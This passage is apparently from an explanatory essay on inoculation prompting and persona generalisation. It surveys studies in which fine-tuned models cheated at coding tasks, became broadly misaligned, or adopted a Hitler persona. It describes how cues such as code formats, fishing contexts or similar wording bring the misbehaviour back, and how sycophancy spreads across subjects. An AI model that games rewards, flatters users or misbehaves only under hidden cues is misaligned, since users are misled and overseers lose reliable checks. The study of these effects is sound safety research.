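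Schreiber and Goldstein cite a drop in misaligned answers from about 20% to about 3% in GPT-4.1-mini. The instruction limited how far the training generalised, but the model still learned to write insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues report that researchers at Anthropic used a similar instruction in reinforcement learning, where a model had learned to cheat at coding tasks. The instruction cut the resulting misalignment by 75 to 90%, and Anthropic has begun using the method to train Claude.

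The method can also separate harmless traits. A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), describes a test in which ordinary training would have made a model both playful and brief. When the model was told to be brief during training, it learned almost all the playfulness and hardly any of the brevity. A developer could use this if an owner's preferred replies happened to be both polite and curt.

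### Cues that bring the behaviour back

An inoculated model may have learned to behave badly only when something resembles the instruction from its training. Tan and colleagues noticed this when they told a model that it wrote secure code and some of the misalignment returned. Dubiński and colleagues later tested several ways of limiting the misalignment, first with ordinary questions and then with cues from the training data.

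| Training | What they measured | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% good conversations | Misaligned answers | Below 0.4% | 25.0%, when the answer had to be in a code format |
| GPT-4o, insecure code and then 10,000 good conversations | Misaligned answers | About 0% | 0.4%, with the same format |
| GPT-4.1, the Hitler answers with an inoculation prompt | Claims to be Hitler | At most 1% in seven of ten models | Nearly 100%, with the inoculation prompt |

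The inoculation prompt in the last row told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", made the Hitler persona return in a substantial share of answers. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and only very similar wording could undo its effect.

In another experiment, the researchers mixed poisonous fish recipes into a larger set of good recipes without fish. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. The model had learned to misbehave in fish-related contexts, even when the question had nothing to do with cooking. An assistant can therefore apply a lesson in too few contexts and, within those contexts, to too many kinds of behaviour.

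How the training examples are produced affects how often the model later gives misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt that asked for them. When the prompt was repeated after training, 21.6% of answers were misaligned if the model had trained on wrong answers written by another model, and 11.6% if it had trained on its own. In a similar test with DeepSeek-V3.1, training on written reasoning as well as the answers cut the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%, possibly because the reasoning gives an innocent explanation for each wrong answer.

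Other work from 2026 tries to predict or prevent these relapses. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt brings back more of the behaviour when the model's internal state resembles its state under the inoculation prompt. Similarity in the prompts' wording is a weaker predictor. Comparing internal states could therefore help developers find prompts that look harmless but bring the behaviour back.

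*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds other prompts to the training, including ones that negate the inoculation. Leaving out the negating prompts made the unwanted behaviour appear in more situations. Winston's near misses worked on the same principle.

Two other papers use an invented label in place of ordinary words because users are unlikely to type it by accident. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), no typed prompt brought back much of the cheating on one group of tasks, but typed descriptions did in two of three models on a set of programming problems. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that mentioning "quarantine", a word related to its label, raised misalignment from 0.21 to 0.51. So far, no version of inoculation reliably limits what a model learns to the intended cases.

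### What a set of manners might teach

None of these researchers trained a model on courtesies, so their results apply to the tea scene only by inference. Suppose the owner tells her assistant over several months that it should have said "welcome", apologised for the cold tea, and let her finish speaking. Both a considerate assistant and a servile one would do all of this. If a developer fine-tuned the assistant on her corrections, it might learn either character as well as the specific behaviours. A servile assistant would also agree with her when she misremembered her medicine dose, even though no correction had mentioned medicine or agreement.

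In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on sycophantic answers to legal questions, then asked them about other subjects, such as finance and sport. The models flattered users about as often on the new subjects as on legal questions. Unsafe advice spread less completely. Training only the later layers of the network limited the spread of unsafe advice, but not of flattery.

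Harmless habits can spread as well. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to mention goblins in their answers, each under a different system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation). A model trained under a prompt calling it "a helpful assistant" also mentioned goblins under many other prompts, while the habit stayed local with some less usual training prompts. Across 120 models and four behaviours, a behaviour tended to spread further when its training prompt put the model in a state close to its default character. A household assistant would probably learn its manners in that default character, so they could spread widely.

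A single "welcome" probably has only a tiny effect, though. Betley and colleagues used thousands of examples of insecure code, and the model was trained on the 90 Hitler answers seven times. If Tan and colleagues are right that surprising examples change a model's character the most, an ordinary "you're welcome" should change it very little. The risk would be greater if an owner rewarded exaggerated deference. These experiments also changed the model's weights. A saved note doesn't, so it can't alter the model's character in the same way, although in *The Memory Trap* notes about kindness did make Claude more lenient towards faulty mathematics.

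The owner could make the servile reading less likely by giving her reason, much as the users in the classroom control did. She could say that she likes to know the assistant has heard her. It would also help to correct the assistant for failing to speak up, such as by saying "You should have told me I had the date wrong," since a considerate assistant would have told her but a servile one would have kept quiet. To find out which character the training had produced, she would have to test more than its replies to thanks, for instance by confidently stating a wrong date to see whether the assistant corrects her.
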